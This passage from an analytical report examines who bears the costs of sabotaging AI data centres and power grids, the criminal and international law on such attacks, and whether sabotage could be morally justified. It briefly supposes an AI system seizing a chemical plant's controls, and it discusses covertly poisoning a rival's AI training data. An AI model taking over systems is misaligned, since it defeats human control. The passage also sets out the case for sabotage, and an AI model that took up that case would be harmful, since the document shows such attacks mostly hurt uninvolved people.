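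An attack on a frontier developer's own data centre would come closer to making AI companies pay. The amount would depend on who owned the building and who insured it.

### The owner, the lender and the insurer

Frontier developers rent many of their data centres, so the company that loses the building may not be the one training the model. If a fire destroys a rented site, the developer loses computing time and has to find other chips, but under many leases it can stop paying rent. The owner loses the site and the rent but still has its debts, and if it can't pay them, the lender shares the loss.

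Insurance shifts part of the loss from the owner to insurers. Property cover pays to repair or replace the building and equipment. Business-interruption cover pays for the owner's lost profit and continuing bills, usually after a short waiting period and for a fixed time, often a year.

Both kinds of cover have a limit, and for the largest sites it may be less than the full value. No insurer wants to risk too much on one site, so a broker has to assemble the cover from many insurers, and even their combined cover may fall short. If the limit on the $10 billion site is $3 billion, the owner bears at least $7 billion of a total loss. Owners accept such limits because an accidental fire rarely destroys more than one building, but an attacker might hit several at once, as Iran did in the Gulf.

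The attacker's identity also affects who pays. Ordinary property policies almost always exclude war, and many exclude terrorism unless the owner pays extra to cover it. An owner could therefore be insured against damage by activists but not against the same damage by a foreign army.

When a state attacks in secret, the insurer and the owner may spend years arguing about whether the attack was an act of war. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia, damaged tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and several insurers refused to pay, citing the war exclusion in their policies. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in early 2024. Lloyd's of London has since required its insurers to exclude major state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies,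 so a company in Merck's position might well lose today.

Governments back some terrorism insurance. In the United States, insurers have to offer it to businesses, and after a very large attack that the Treasury has certified as terrorism, the government pays 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above a deductible. It can recover some of this money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, so an attack on a data centre could slightly raise insurance costs for unrelated businesses in other states.

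Ordinary premiums spread the cost in a similar way. Suppose insurers pay out $3 billion and recover it over five years from the owners of data centres worth $1 trillion. The extra premium is 0.06 per cent of a site's value per year, or $6 million for a $10 billion site, which is very little for a company that spends billions on chips. Premiums would rise more if insurers concluded that attacks had become more likely. If they raised their estimate of the annual chance of a total loss from one in 1,000 to one in 200, the expected cost of covering the first $3 billion of that loss would rise from $3 million to $15 million a year. Even that increase would hardly discourage anyone from building, though insurers might refuse to cover the most exposed sites at any price.

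### Cloud customers and their users

When a data centre that serves many companies fails, the failure affects all of them. According to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), three large banks in the United Arab Emirates and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan reported outages after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026. Careem, an app that millions of residents use to order taxis and food, also went down. Its drivers presumably lost fares, and no cloud contract would have compensated them.

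Customers who had to keep their data inside the country, such as hospitals, banks and government agencies, had the hardest time. Christian describes them as trapped, since they couldn't legally move their work to a region that was still running. According to the *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times, the UAE later let some organisations move data abroad while Amazon made repairs. This meant relaxing a data-protection rule to keep those organisations' services going.

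Amazon waived charges, but that covers only the cloud bill. If a payment company spends $2,000 a day on cloud services and earns $100,000 a day from customers, a full refund replaces 2 per cent of its lost revenue. Cloud contracts typically limit the provider's liability to credits of this kind. Customers who want to be safer next time have to pay for a second copy of their systems in another region, which Christian expects to raise companies' cloud spending.

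### The Berlin blackout

When attackers hit a shared power network instead, many households and businesses can lose electricity. Early on 3 January 2026, an arson attack in Berlin cut power to about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses in the south-west of the city. More than 100,000 people lived in the affected area.

The grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, at first expected to restore power that evening, but it had to reconnect people in stages. The Senate, Berlin's government, lists these stages in an answer to parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Krisenmanagement des Senats bei Stromausfall II* (2026)). About 27,200 households were still without power on the evening of 5 January, and nearly everyone had it back by 14:10 on 7 January. Stromnetz Berlin says the outage lasted around 100 hours and calls it the longest in the city's post-war history (*Electricity is now restored for everyone*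 (2026)). Based on the Senate's timetable, the average household went without power for up to about three days.

It was freezing throughout the power cut. About 12,000 homes lost their district heating because the pumps had no electricity, and most other heating systems stopped for the same reason. Landlines, mobile phones and the internet failed too. It took about 48 hours to set up mobile masts at the edge of the area, and even then people could call for help only where the signal reached, according to a review by the district administration, Bezirksamt Steglitz-Zehlendorf's *Bericht zur Nachbereitung der Krisenbewältigung durch das Bezirksamt nach dem Anschlag* (2026).

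The district has the oldest population in Berlin, and 2,760 people over 85 lived in the affected area. Others depended on ventilators or dialysis at home, but the authorities did not know how many there were or where they lived. When worried relatives and friends called, the district sent staff to check on about 60 people, but it could not have visited everyone who might have needed help.

Five hospitals lost mains power. Their emergency departments and intensive-care units had backup electricity, and all five hospitals had full power again by the next morning. None had to move patients for lack of power, although a locked psychiatric unit moved seven for safety. The 74 affected care facilities waited longer, some until late on the third day. Most of them had not prepared properly for an emergency, although the authorities had repeatedly asked them to. On the morning of Monday 5 January,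 seven of the area's nine pharmacies were closed, including one that was supposed to be on emergency duty.

An 83-year-old woman died during the blackout. A relative found her lifeless in her flat on the Tuesday evening, and paramedics could not revive her. Volksstimme's *Stromausfall in Berlin* (2026) reports that the police gave no cause of death, so it is unclear whether the cold or the failed phones contributed. About 15 per cent of people over 85 die in a typical year, so among 2,760 of them, four or five would typically die in any four days. A few extra deaths would be hard to detect in such a small group, and the Senate keeps no record of injuries caused by the cold.

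No AI project is known to have lost any time. Lubrano says those who claimed responsibility wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and AI's power-hungry data centres. But according to the district's review, the power station they were targeting kept producing. The review lists schools, youth clubs, refugee shelters and cemetery chapels among the affected facilities. Even if a data centre had been in the area, it would probably have had its own generators, which most homes lack.

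*Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), by the Polish research centre OSW, reported in January that the authorities considered the claim of responsibility authentic and had no suspects in custody. A group calling itself the original Vulkangruppe distanced itself from the attack. In July, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reported that investigators had apparently identified suspects. If a court convicts anyone, the victims could seek compensation, but few arsonists could afford to pay it.

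### Who paid in Berlin

The city approved 2,933 of 3,116 claims and refunded residents just under €900,000 of their hotel bills, according to finanzen.at's *Staat zahlt 900.000 Euro für Hotelkosten nach Stromausfall* (2026). The average was €52 to €55 per person per night, so the money covered about 17,000 person-nights, or roughly three or four thousand people each night. The emergency shelters were mostly 10 to 15 per cent full at night, so most residents must have gone to friends and relatives or stayed in their cold flats, for which this scheme paid nothing.

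Nobody knows what the blackout cost households in total. The Senate keeps no count because residents did not have to report damage and the Senate takes no part in settling claims, according to Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Lehren aus dem Blackout in Berlin (5)* (2026). Tenants may be entitled to a lower rent for the days when their flats were barely habitable, which would shift part of the loss to landlords, but each tenant has to claim it individually and may need a lawyer. The grid operator offered to repair its own control units in electric heating systems for free, but residents had to pay for any other failed parts, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf*.

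Businesses lost sales, stock and working time. DW's *Power outage costs Berlin economy millions of euros* (2026) cites a business association's estimate that the outage affected 3,000 companies and caused millions of euros in losses. The grid operator's lower figure of 2,200 counts commercial customers. Most of the 150 companies in one old industrial complex could not operate. Some firms elsewhere fared better because they had generators or had already stopped production for their annual stocktaking.

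Many of these firms probably had business-interruption insurance that did not help. A standard policy pays when damage to the insured company's own property stops its work. Here the damage was to somebody else's cables, which usually requires an extension to the policy. Insurers also sell food businesses cover for refrigerated goods, though a small café may well have decided it wasn't worth the premium. German employers generally have to keep paying staff when a power cut stops work, so most employees lost less than the self-employed did.

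The blackout mainly took up the emergency services' time. Police worked 58,977 hours on it between 3 and 16 January, about as much as 37 officers work in a year. They answered 1,015 calls in the area over four days, compared with 669 and 617 in similar periods before and after, according to Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Lehren aus dem Blackout in Berlin (2)* (2026). The relief organisations relied almost entirely on volunteers, whose employers had to do without them from the Monday onwards. The army billed the district only €501.97 for helping to feed people.

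The city's finance ministry refunds the district's other expenses after the end of the year, so taxpayers across Berlin pay for them. In January the only repair cost the Senate could give for public infrastructure was about €25,000 for traffic lights, according to an answer published by the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. The Senate does not seem to have published the cost of repairing the grid. The city owns the grid operator, which earns its money from charges on electricity bills, so its customers will probably pay for those repairs. The operator invested €375 million in the network in 2024 and expected to invest more than €460 million in 2025 (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Linksterroristischer Anschlag* (2026)). A few million more for repairs would barely raise anyone's bill, but the Senate also plans extensive video surveillance of vulnerable points and other protective measures.

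The Berlin blackout was easier to cope with because the area was narrow enough for mobile residents to reach shops outside it, the water supply kept working, and the district is somewhat better off than most of the city. A similar outage in a poorer or larger area would probably have done more harm, because fewer people could have paid for a hotel up front and claimed the money back later.

### Adlershof, Grenoble and Grünheide

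In September 2025, anarchists attacked the power supply of the Adlershof technology park in Berlin. Tens of thousands of households lost electricity, some for days, and Lubrano puts the damage at tens of millions of euros. The technology companies presumably bore some of that cost, but most of the people who lost power had no connection to them.

In 2022, attackers near Grenoble said they were targeting two companies, a maker of microelectronic components and a semiconductor manufacturer. They also cut off thousands of people and hundreds of other businesses. Even if the two companies lost several days of production, most of those affected were not the stated targets.

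The March 2024 attack on the power supply to Tesla's car factory in Grünheide, near Berlin, stopped production for several days, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. If that is right, the intended target bore a very large share of the cost. But a company has reason to give a high figure after an attack, and lost production is easy to overstate. A factory that makes 1,000 cars a day worth €40,000 each postpones €200 million of sales when it closes for five days. It still has the parts and can build many of the missing cars later by working overtime, so its real loss may be much less than €200 million.

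Tesla also develops AI, but this factory makes electric cars. The attack was expensive for Tesla and did not obviously slow its AI work.

### What the 2021 chip shortage did to car buyers

An attack large enough to cause a chip shortage would also affect people far from the damage. The best historical comparison is the shortage of 2021, though sabotage didn't cause it. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began in 2020, and chipmakers gave the capacity to companies making computers, phones and other electronics. When demand for cars recovered sooner than expected, carmakers had to wait behind those companies for chips.

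The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the chip shortage and lose $210 billion in revenue. Many of the missing chips cost only a few dollars, but a car that lacks one can't leave the factory. By December, used cars in the United States cost 37 per cent more than a year earlier, and new cars 12 per cent more.

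Large customers with steady orders mostly got their chips first, although even Apple said supply problems, including the chip shortage, cost it about $6 billion in sales in one quarter. Carmakers put the chips they had into their most profitable models, and General Motors made a record operating profit that year. Cheap new cars became especially scarce as a result, so people who needed an inexpensive car to get to work paid for much of the shortage, though they had played no part in the ordering mistakes that caused it.

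A shortage of AI chips would cause smaller losses outside the AI industry, for each dollar of missing chips, than a shortage of car chips. A car missing one chip is unusable until the chip arrives, but a company with 5 per cent less computing power can still do most of its work by using a smaller model or waiting until night, when demand is lower. This would hold at least until hospitals, banks and factories depend on AI as completely as a car depends on its engine controller.

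In a chip shortage, the largest AI companies would probably still be supplied first because they have long-term contracts. Universities, small companies and public agencies rent chips by the hour or buy them in small quantities, so they would feel the shortage soonest. This group includes some AI safety researchers, so an attack intended to give them more time could take away the chips they need for their experiments.

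Replacing lost AI chips could also make phones and laptops dearer, because they use memory from the same manufacturers as AI servers.

### Who gains

Because rents rise after an attack, companies with undamaged computing capacity could gain more than the victims lost. At the March 2026 rental price, the world's 16 million H100 equivalents would earn about $330 billion a year if they were all rented out. Destroying 5 per cent of them would cost the victims about $16 billion a year in rent. If the price then rose by 5 per cent, the other owners would take in about $20 billion more a year, or about $50 billion more if buyers were less willing to cut back and the price rose by 14 per cent.

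These sums are upper estimates because long contracts fix the rent on many chips, and large companies use most of their own chips themselves. A company that uses its own chips earns no extra cash when rents rise, although its advantage over rivals who have to rent grows. Still, frontier AI companies as a group might not lose from an attack on one of them.

Other businesses would gain too. Chipmakers would sell the replacements, builders would repair the site, and security firms would find new customers. Sabotage may also help the attackers' political opponents. Anarchists claimed the attack that caused the Berlin blackout, but OSW thought it had helped the AfD, a far-right opposition party, which was the only party to give residents coordinated help.

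### Whether the costs fall on those responsible

If an attacker destroyed a large data centre that a frontier developer owned, the developer would bear most of the direct cost. For example, if the site cost $10 billion to replace and was insured for $3 billion, the developer would have to cover the other $7 billion. Taxpayers would share the loss, because a profitable American company can generally deduct what it spends on replacement from its taxable income. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, that could reduce its tax bill by almost $1.5 billion. Shareholders would bear the remaining $5.5 billion. They include many people who hold the shares through their pensions without having chosen them, because the largest technology companies make up a big part of most stock-market funds.

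The claim that sabotage makes AI companies pay is mostly right for attacks that shut down a data centre, as it was for Tesla and its cars. But no private group is known to have shut down a working data centre. Such groups have attacked shared power lines, and nearly all the losses fell on other people. In Berlin, households went without electricity for a combined total of up to about 138,000 days, and there is no sign that AI development slowed.

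People on the same power line also have much less influence over AI than the companies do. They can vote, object to a local data centre or stop using a product, but they don't decide which models a developer trains. The table compares the main groups.

| Group | Kind of loss | Compensation | Say over AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the damaged site | Building, chips, rent | Partial, up to the insurance limit; often none after an act of war | Large if it also develops AI, otherwise some |
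| Developer renting the site | Time, dearer replacement chips | Usually little | Large |
| Lender | Unpaid debt | Partial, from insurance or what is left of the site | Some, through the terms of loans |
| Insurers | Claims | Mostly recovered through later premiums | Little |
| Cloud customers | Outages, lost data, lost sales | Usually a reduced bill | Little |
| Users of their services | Failed payments, lost earnings | Rarely any | Very little |
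| Households on the same network | Heat, light, phones, possibly health | Hotel bills in Berlin; otherwise depends on insurance | Very little |
| Businesses on the same network | Sales, stock, wages for idle staff | Only with the right insurance | Very little |
| Buyers of AI and electronics | Higher prices, worse service | None | Little |
| Workers and emergency crews | Danger, extra work, sometimes lost pay | Wages for most, little for volunteers | Very little |
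| Taxpayers | Relief, policing, lost tax revenue | None | Some, through elections |
| Rivals with spare capacity | None; they gain customers and higher rents | Not needed | Large |

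## What the law says about sabotage

Almost any deliberate damage to a data centre is both a crime and grounds for a lawsuit. Wanting to slow AI does not excuse it, and the sentence can be longer if the saboteur also hoped to coerce the government. Different rules apply to sabotage by states, and they are much harder to enforce.

### Federal offences in the United States

American prosecutors don't need a special offence for data centres because several general ones already fit.

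| Federal offence | What prosecutors have to prove | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Arson of commercial property | Malicious damage, or an attempt at it, by fire or explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Damage to an energy facility | Knowing and wilful damage above $100,000, or any damage that significantly interrupts the facility's work | Up to 20 years |
| Intentional damage to a computer | Unauthorised damage through code or commands, with losses of at least $5,000 or another listed harm | Up to 10 years for a first offence |
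| Sabotage of national-defence material | Wilful damage with intent to obstruct national defence | Up to 20 years |

Under the arson provision of the U.S. Code, a failed attempt carries the same penalty as a completed attack. If anyone is hurt, including a firefighter, the sentence rises to between 7 and 40 years in prison, and if anyone dies, it can be life imprisonment or death. Using fire to commit another federal felony adds a mandatory ten years to the sentence for that felony.

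The provision covers a building if its owner uses it in interstate or foreign commerce, which is true of almost every commercial data centre. It may not cover a private home. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that it did not cover an ordinary owner-occupied house. This could matter in the case of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, although the federal complaint also describes an attempt to burn OpenAI's headquarters.

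He faces between 5 and 20 years on the federal explosives charge and up to 10 more for possessing an unregistered firearm (Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). California has charged him separately with attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry 19 years to life (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). His lawyer says that the case is overcharged (El Nuevo Día, *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*, 2026) and that he was suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). If he was, that could affect the most serious charge, attempted murder, which requires an intent to kill.

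Someone who attacks the power supply instead of the data centre commits a different offence. The U.S. Code section *Destruction of an energy facility* covers anything that produces, stores, transmits or distributes electricity, even if it is still under construction. Damage of between $5,000 and $100,000 carries up to five years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1673* calls this a specific-intent crime, so a contractor who carelessly cut a cable would not be guilty.

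In the Mesa substation case, the alleged damage is large enough to put the offence in the 20-year bracket. However, the county attorney brought the case, on five state felony counts according to KJZZ. Federal prosecutors could still add their own charges, since American law lets a state and the federal government each prosecute the same act.

Prosecutors can also bring charges years after an attack, and for arson they generally have ten years to do so. In June 2026, federal prosecutors charged two people over a 2022 attack with fire and explosives on the office of a construction company that was building a police training centre activists opposed (Butso, 2026, *2 face federal charges in attack on Atlanta police training center contractor*).

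The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers sabotage by software. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so stopping a training run can count even if no chips are broken. The maximum prison sentence rises to 20 years if the offender recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if someone dies.

The U.S. sabotage statute, *Destruction of national-defense materials, national-defense premises, or national-defense utilities*, requires an intent to injure, interfere with or obstruct the national defence. In 2012 three peace activists broke into a nuclear-weapons site in Tennessee, and a jury convicted them under this statute. An appeals court overturned those convictions in 2015 because the activists had cut fences and painted slogans without meaning to weaken the country's defences, and their actions were not practically certain to do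 so. Someone who damaged a computing cluster to slow the development of a commercial chatbot could make a similar argument, but it would be much weaker if they knew that the armed forces depended on the same cluster.

Under the U.S. Code's *Destruction of war material, war premises, or war utilities*, it is enough in wartime or a declared national emergency that the saboteur had "reason to believe" the act may obstruct defence, and the maximum sentence is 30 years. The United States has had dozens of declared emergencies in force at once, mostly to support sanctions, and a court probably would not accept one of those as sufficient.

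### What "domestic terrorism" means in American law

Federal law defines domestic terrorism as a crime dangerous to human life, committed mainly in the United States, that appears intended to intimidate civilians or to influence the government by coercion, mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. The definition carries no penalty, so nobody can be convicted of domestic terrorism under it. But it widens some investigative powers, for example by letting judges issue search warrants that reach beyond their own districts.

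The sentencing guidelines recommend a far longer prison term for a defendant who commits certain federal crimes to coerce a government or retaliate against it. These crimes include arson of commercial property, serious damage to energy facilities and sabotage of defence material.

Jessica Reznicek damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline to stop its construction, and the rule raised her recommended sentence from roughly three or four years to at least 17. In 2021 the judge gave her eight years and ordered her to pay about $3.2 million. Her case is probably the closest guide to what an American court would do with a sincere activist who damaged AI infrastructure without hurting anyone.

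Whether the rule applies depends on whom the saboteur hoped to influence. Breaking a company's machines just to stop them is not obviously an attempt to coerce the government, but it would look like one if the saboteur also issued a manifesto demanding a ban on AI. The federal prosecutor in the Altman case said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

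Many states also punish damage to "critical infrastructure" more heavily than other damage, often under laws passed after the pipeline protests of 2016 and 2017. Oklahoma's law allows up to ten years in prison, and an organisation that conspires with the offender can be fined ten times as much as the offender. Whether a data centre counts depends on each state's list of facilities, which commonly includes substations. The newest data-centre laws mostly regulate the operators. The seven that California's governor signed in September 2026 deal with electricity costs and water use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills to regulate data center industry, criticizes Trump for inaction* (2026).

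### Britain and Germany

In England and Wales, criminal damage carries up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender used fire or meant to endanger life. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, deliberately impairing a computer also carries up to ten years. The maximum rises to 14 years for serious economic or environmental damage, and to life if the act seriously threatens human welfare or national security.

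The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of sabotage, which also carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The damage can be temporary, and includes making something less available or reliable. But prosecutors have to show a link to a foreign power and a purpose that the offender knew, or ought to have known, was prejudicial to the United Kingdom's safety or interests. The offence would therefore cover an arsonist hired by a rival country, but not an activist acting for her own reasons, even if that country happened to benefit. Dylan Earl, who organised an arson attack on a London warehouse for Russia's Wagner Group, was among the first people convicted under the Act and was jailed for 17 years in 2025.

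The British government declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators more government help with threats and outages but creates no new crime. A 2023 law makes it an offence to interfere with "key national infrastructure". The law's original list of such infrastructure includes electricity generation but not data centres, though ministers can add to it.

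Britain defines terrorism more broadly than the United States does, because serious damage to property can be enough if the aim is to influence the government for a political cause. The British government used this definition in July 2025 to ban Palestine Action, whose members had damaged military aircraft. The group challenged the ban in court.

Under German law, the sabotage offence depends on what the attack disrupts. Computer sabotage against a business carries up to five years in prison, or ten in especially serious cases, such as those that cause a very large loss or interrupt supplies the population needs. The same maximums apply to disrupting public services, an offence that covers electricity, water, heating and other vital supplies. A site that only trains AI models would probably not count as a vital supply, but the power line to it would. Arson of a building or of technical equipment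 carries one to ten years.

After the Berlin blackout, federal prosecutors opened an investigation into suspected membership of a terrorist organisation, anti-constitutional sabotage, arson and disruption of public services. So an attack that causes a blackout without affecting AI may bring heavier charges than one that stops a training run.

### Employees and contractors

An insider with a valid password can still commit the main American offence of intentional computer damage, which covers unauthorised damage even when the access was authorised.

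Michael Thomas, who managed computer systems for a software company, deleted files and disabled alerts before he quit. He argued on appeal that deleting files was part of his job, so none of the damage could be unauthorised. The court rejected this in 2017 because the company had never allowed him to delete files in order to harm it. In August 2025, a federal court in Ohio sentenced the software developer Davis Lu to four years for sabotaging his employer's network.

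Permission to be in the office is also no defence to other crimes committed there. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee, not with sabotage, but with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

The employer can sue as well, as ByteDance did. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims claim compensation, and an insider has usually also broken a contract and a duty of loyalty. If an engineer made 100,000 chips useless for a day, the lost computing time alone would be worth about $5.6 million at March 2026 rental prices. Bankruptcy would probably not clear the debt, since American courts generally won't cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury.

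An employee who thinks a project is dangerous has more legal protection if she reports it than if she sabotages it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so the law protects her even if she turns out to be wrong. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel.

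SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an ordinary engineer who notices something alarming. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. Other California law protects employees generally when they report suspected illegality to the government. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

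None of these laws protects a worker who damages equipment. British law also withdraws protection from a disclosure if the worker commits an offence by making it. An insider who reports a danger and then disables the machines could go to prison for the damage even if the report is protected.

### The necessity defence

A saboteur who admits the act may still plead necessity, claiming that the crime prevented something worse. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court set out what defendants have to show:

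1. They faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser.
2. They acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. They reasonably expected their act to avert that harm directly.
4. They had no legal alternative.

The defendants had disrupted a tax office in Tucson to protest American policy in El Salvador. The court held that the necessity defense is never available for indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law other than the one being protested. It reasoned that disrupting a tax office would not stop a foreign war, and that protesters always have a lawful alternative because Congress can change any policy.

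A saboteur could answer that his protest is direct, because he is breaking the machines he thinks are dangerous. That argument may exempt him from the blanket rule, but he would still have to establish all four elements.

To decide whether the attack was the lesser evil, the court would compare the damage with the harm that the defendant could reasonably expect to prevent. Human extinction is worse than a burnt building, but if a single attack had only a minute chance of preventing extinction, the certain damage and the danger to firefighters and neighbours would weigh much more heavily against it. A sincere belief is not enough if the judge finds it unreasonable, and experts disagree sharply about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

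Imminence usually means that the harm is about to happen. A model that might be dangerous in two years does not qualify, however bad the danger. People who worry about AI can fairly object that by the time the danger is imminent, it may be too late to stop it. Courts keep the rule anyway, because without it anyone with an alarming forecast could break the law and leave a jury to decide whether the forecast was right.

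The third element is even harder to meet. A private attack far larger than any known one would still delay the growth of the world's stock of AI chips by only hours, so an economist's testimony about its effect would probably help the prosecution.

Opponents of AI development also have many legal alternatives to sabotage. The Los Angeles Times reports that dozens of cities and counties in California alone have proposed or adopted moratoria on data centres, and that a July poll found 73 per cent of residents opposed building them in their communities. A defendant may argue that none of this will stop frontier AI in time, but judges generally ask whether a reasonable lawful course was open, and a campaign counts as one even if it has failed so far.

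For contrast, suppose an engineer on a night shift sees an AI system taking over the controls of a chemical plant and cuts its power, because nobody with authority is answering the phone. The harm is minutes away, cutting the power stops it, and there is no time for anything else. Necessity was made for cases like this. (She may not even need it, since the company would probably have wanted her to do it.)

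The leading British case, *R v Jones* (2006), involved much more serious damage. In 2003 protesters broke into RAF Fairford, an air base in England, and some damaged vehicles that supplied American bombers, hoping to hinder the invasion of Iraq. They argued that the law allows reasonable force to prevent crime, and that the invasion was the crime of aggression. The defence failed because the House of Lords ruled that aggression is a crime in international law but not in English law. Lord Hoffmann added that people in a democracy with working courts normally have to leave law enforcement to the state. A saboteur of AI would have an even weaker defence, because training a large model is not generally a crime in English or international law.

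Judges often decide these questions before the jury hears the defence, and can exclude all evidence about the danger. Some juries that heard the defence have acquitted. In 2007, one acquitted two other men who had tried to disable bombers at Fairford. The next year, a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had caused about £30,000 of damage at Kingsnorth, a coal-fired power station, and argued that they were protecting property from climate change. Another acquitted campaigners who had wrecked computers at the Derry offices of the arms company Raytheon during Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon.

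The Derry case is the closest to AI sabotage, but the defendants could point to a war in which people were already dying. Juries don't give reasons, and an acquittal binds no later court. Higher courts have also narrowed the defences available to protesters. Some climate protesters argued that owners would have consented to the damage if they had understood the climate crisis, but the Court of Appeal largely ended that defence in 2024. In Germany, a local court in Flensburg acquitted a climate activist on grounds of necessity in 2022, but a higher court overturned the verdict the following year.

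### When a state attacks another country's AI

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. They may use force with the consent of the country concerned, with authorisation from the Security Council, or in self-defence against an armed attack. Many governments extend the right of self-defence to an attack that is about to happen.

Bombing a foreign data centre in peacetime is plainly a use of force, so the attacker would have to claim self-defence. That claim would be difficult to make about a training run. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter, even though the link between a reactor and a weapon is well understood. The link between a future model and a weapon is much more speculative.

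This creates a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it is an unlawful threat. If a state openly warned that it would bomb any data centre used to try to build superintelligence, the warning itself would therefore probably break the Charter. Supporters could reply that a rival close to superintelligence is as dangerous as an army at the border, but no court has accepted a similar argument.

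Covert cyber operations are less clearly illegal. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They conclude that China's research is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. The research also does not usually break international law in a way that would entitle the United States to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make a wrongdoer stop.

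So the operation has to be lawful in itself, and Corn and Jensen think it could be. They find no rule of international law against sabotage as such, just as there is none against espionage. Poisoning data would probably not count as a use of force. They consider the question harder for operations like Stuxnet. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet as a use of force because it broke machines, although no state has formally said so. By that standard, malware that physically ruined a hall of AI chips would be much more likely to count as a use of force than malware that spoiled a dataset.

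Below that line, the rule of non-intervention still applies. It prohibits a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as economic policy. A country that secretly slows a rival's training run to gain time makes the rival's policy less successful, but arguably doesn't force it to choose a different one. If the country then offers to stop in exchange for an end to frontier research, the coercion is obvious. MAIM depends on the rival knowing what will happen and changing course, so it fits the definition of coercion better than secret sabotage does.

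Corn and Jensen's conclusion is more permissive than many governments would accept. France, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, hold that a cyber operation can violate a country's sovereignty even without coercion, whereas Britain has said that no such separate rule exists for cyberspace. Disabling servers on another country's territory is probably illegal under the first view but may not be under the second. The law also lets China do to American data whatever it lets the United States do to Chinese data, so the country with the most to lose has reason to be careful about the permissive view.

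### When a data centre is a military objective

Once a war has begun, a second body of law governs what each side may attack, regardless of who started it. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Countries that never ratified the protocol, including the United States and Iran, generally accept a similar test as customary law.

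Iran justified its strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres by saying that the company supported the American military. Amazon does sell cloud services to the Pentagon, but the legal test for a military target applies to the building rather than its owner. Iran would therefore need to show that those particular sites were being used for military work, or were about to be. Even if it could, whether it had any right to use force in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain would be a separate question.

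Ukraine's strikes on Yandex raise questions about the law on how states may fight more than the law on when they may use force, since Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion. The case for calling Yandex's computers a military objective is strong if Russian forces used them to plan operations or process intelligence, but weak if they mainly ran a search engine and trained a consumer chatbot. The United States defines military objectives more broadly than most countries and accepts attacks on some industries that pay for a war, which might include a profitable technology company.

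A site that trains frontier models for possible future use does not fit the test well. An army may attack a site because of how the enemy intends to use it, but the attack must offer a definite military advantage. Destroying a model that might help the enemy's military in a year offers little definite advantage now. That would change if the enemy were about to put the finished model into its weapons.

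An attack on a lawful target can still be illegal. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attacker has to take feasible precautions to reduce it. For a shared data centre, the attacker has to consider harm to the hospitals and banks that use the same servers as the army. Lawyers agree that injuries and physical damage count as harm, but disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law protects, and so about how much weight an attacker has to give to records that a strike would erase.

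## Whether sabotage could be morally justified

People have sometimes been right to break the law, so the fact that sabotage is a crime does not settle whether it is wrong. Almost everyone would approve of a passer-by who smashed a car window to save a child from the heat. The best argument for sabotaging AI has the same form:

1. Advanced AI threatens to kill a very large number of people.
2. Lawful ways of preventing this have failed or will take too long.
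3. Damaging the equipment makes the disaster less likely.
4. Lives matter far more than property.

If all four claims are true, sabotage may even be a duty. Hardly anyone disputes the fourth. The passer-by can confirm the other three by seeing that the child is in danger, that nobody has a key, and that breaking the window would let her out. The corresponding claims about AI are much harder to check.

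### Defences of property damage

Philosophers have mostly discussed environmental sabotage. In *Ecosabotage and Civil Disobedience* (1990), Michael Martin thought a utilitarian defence of such sabotage was promising, since some acts might prevent more harm than they caused. But he found that the saboteurs of the time had not fully made that case for particular acts.

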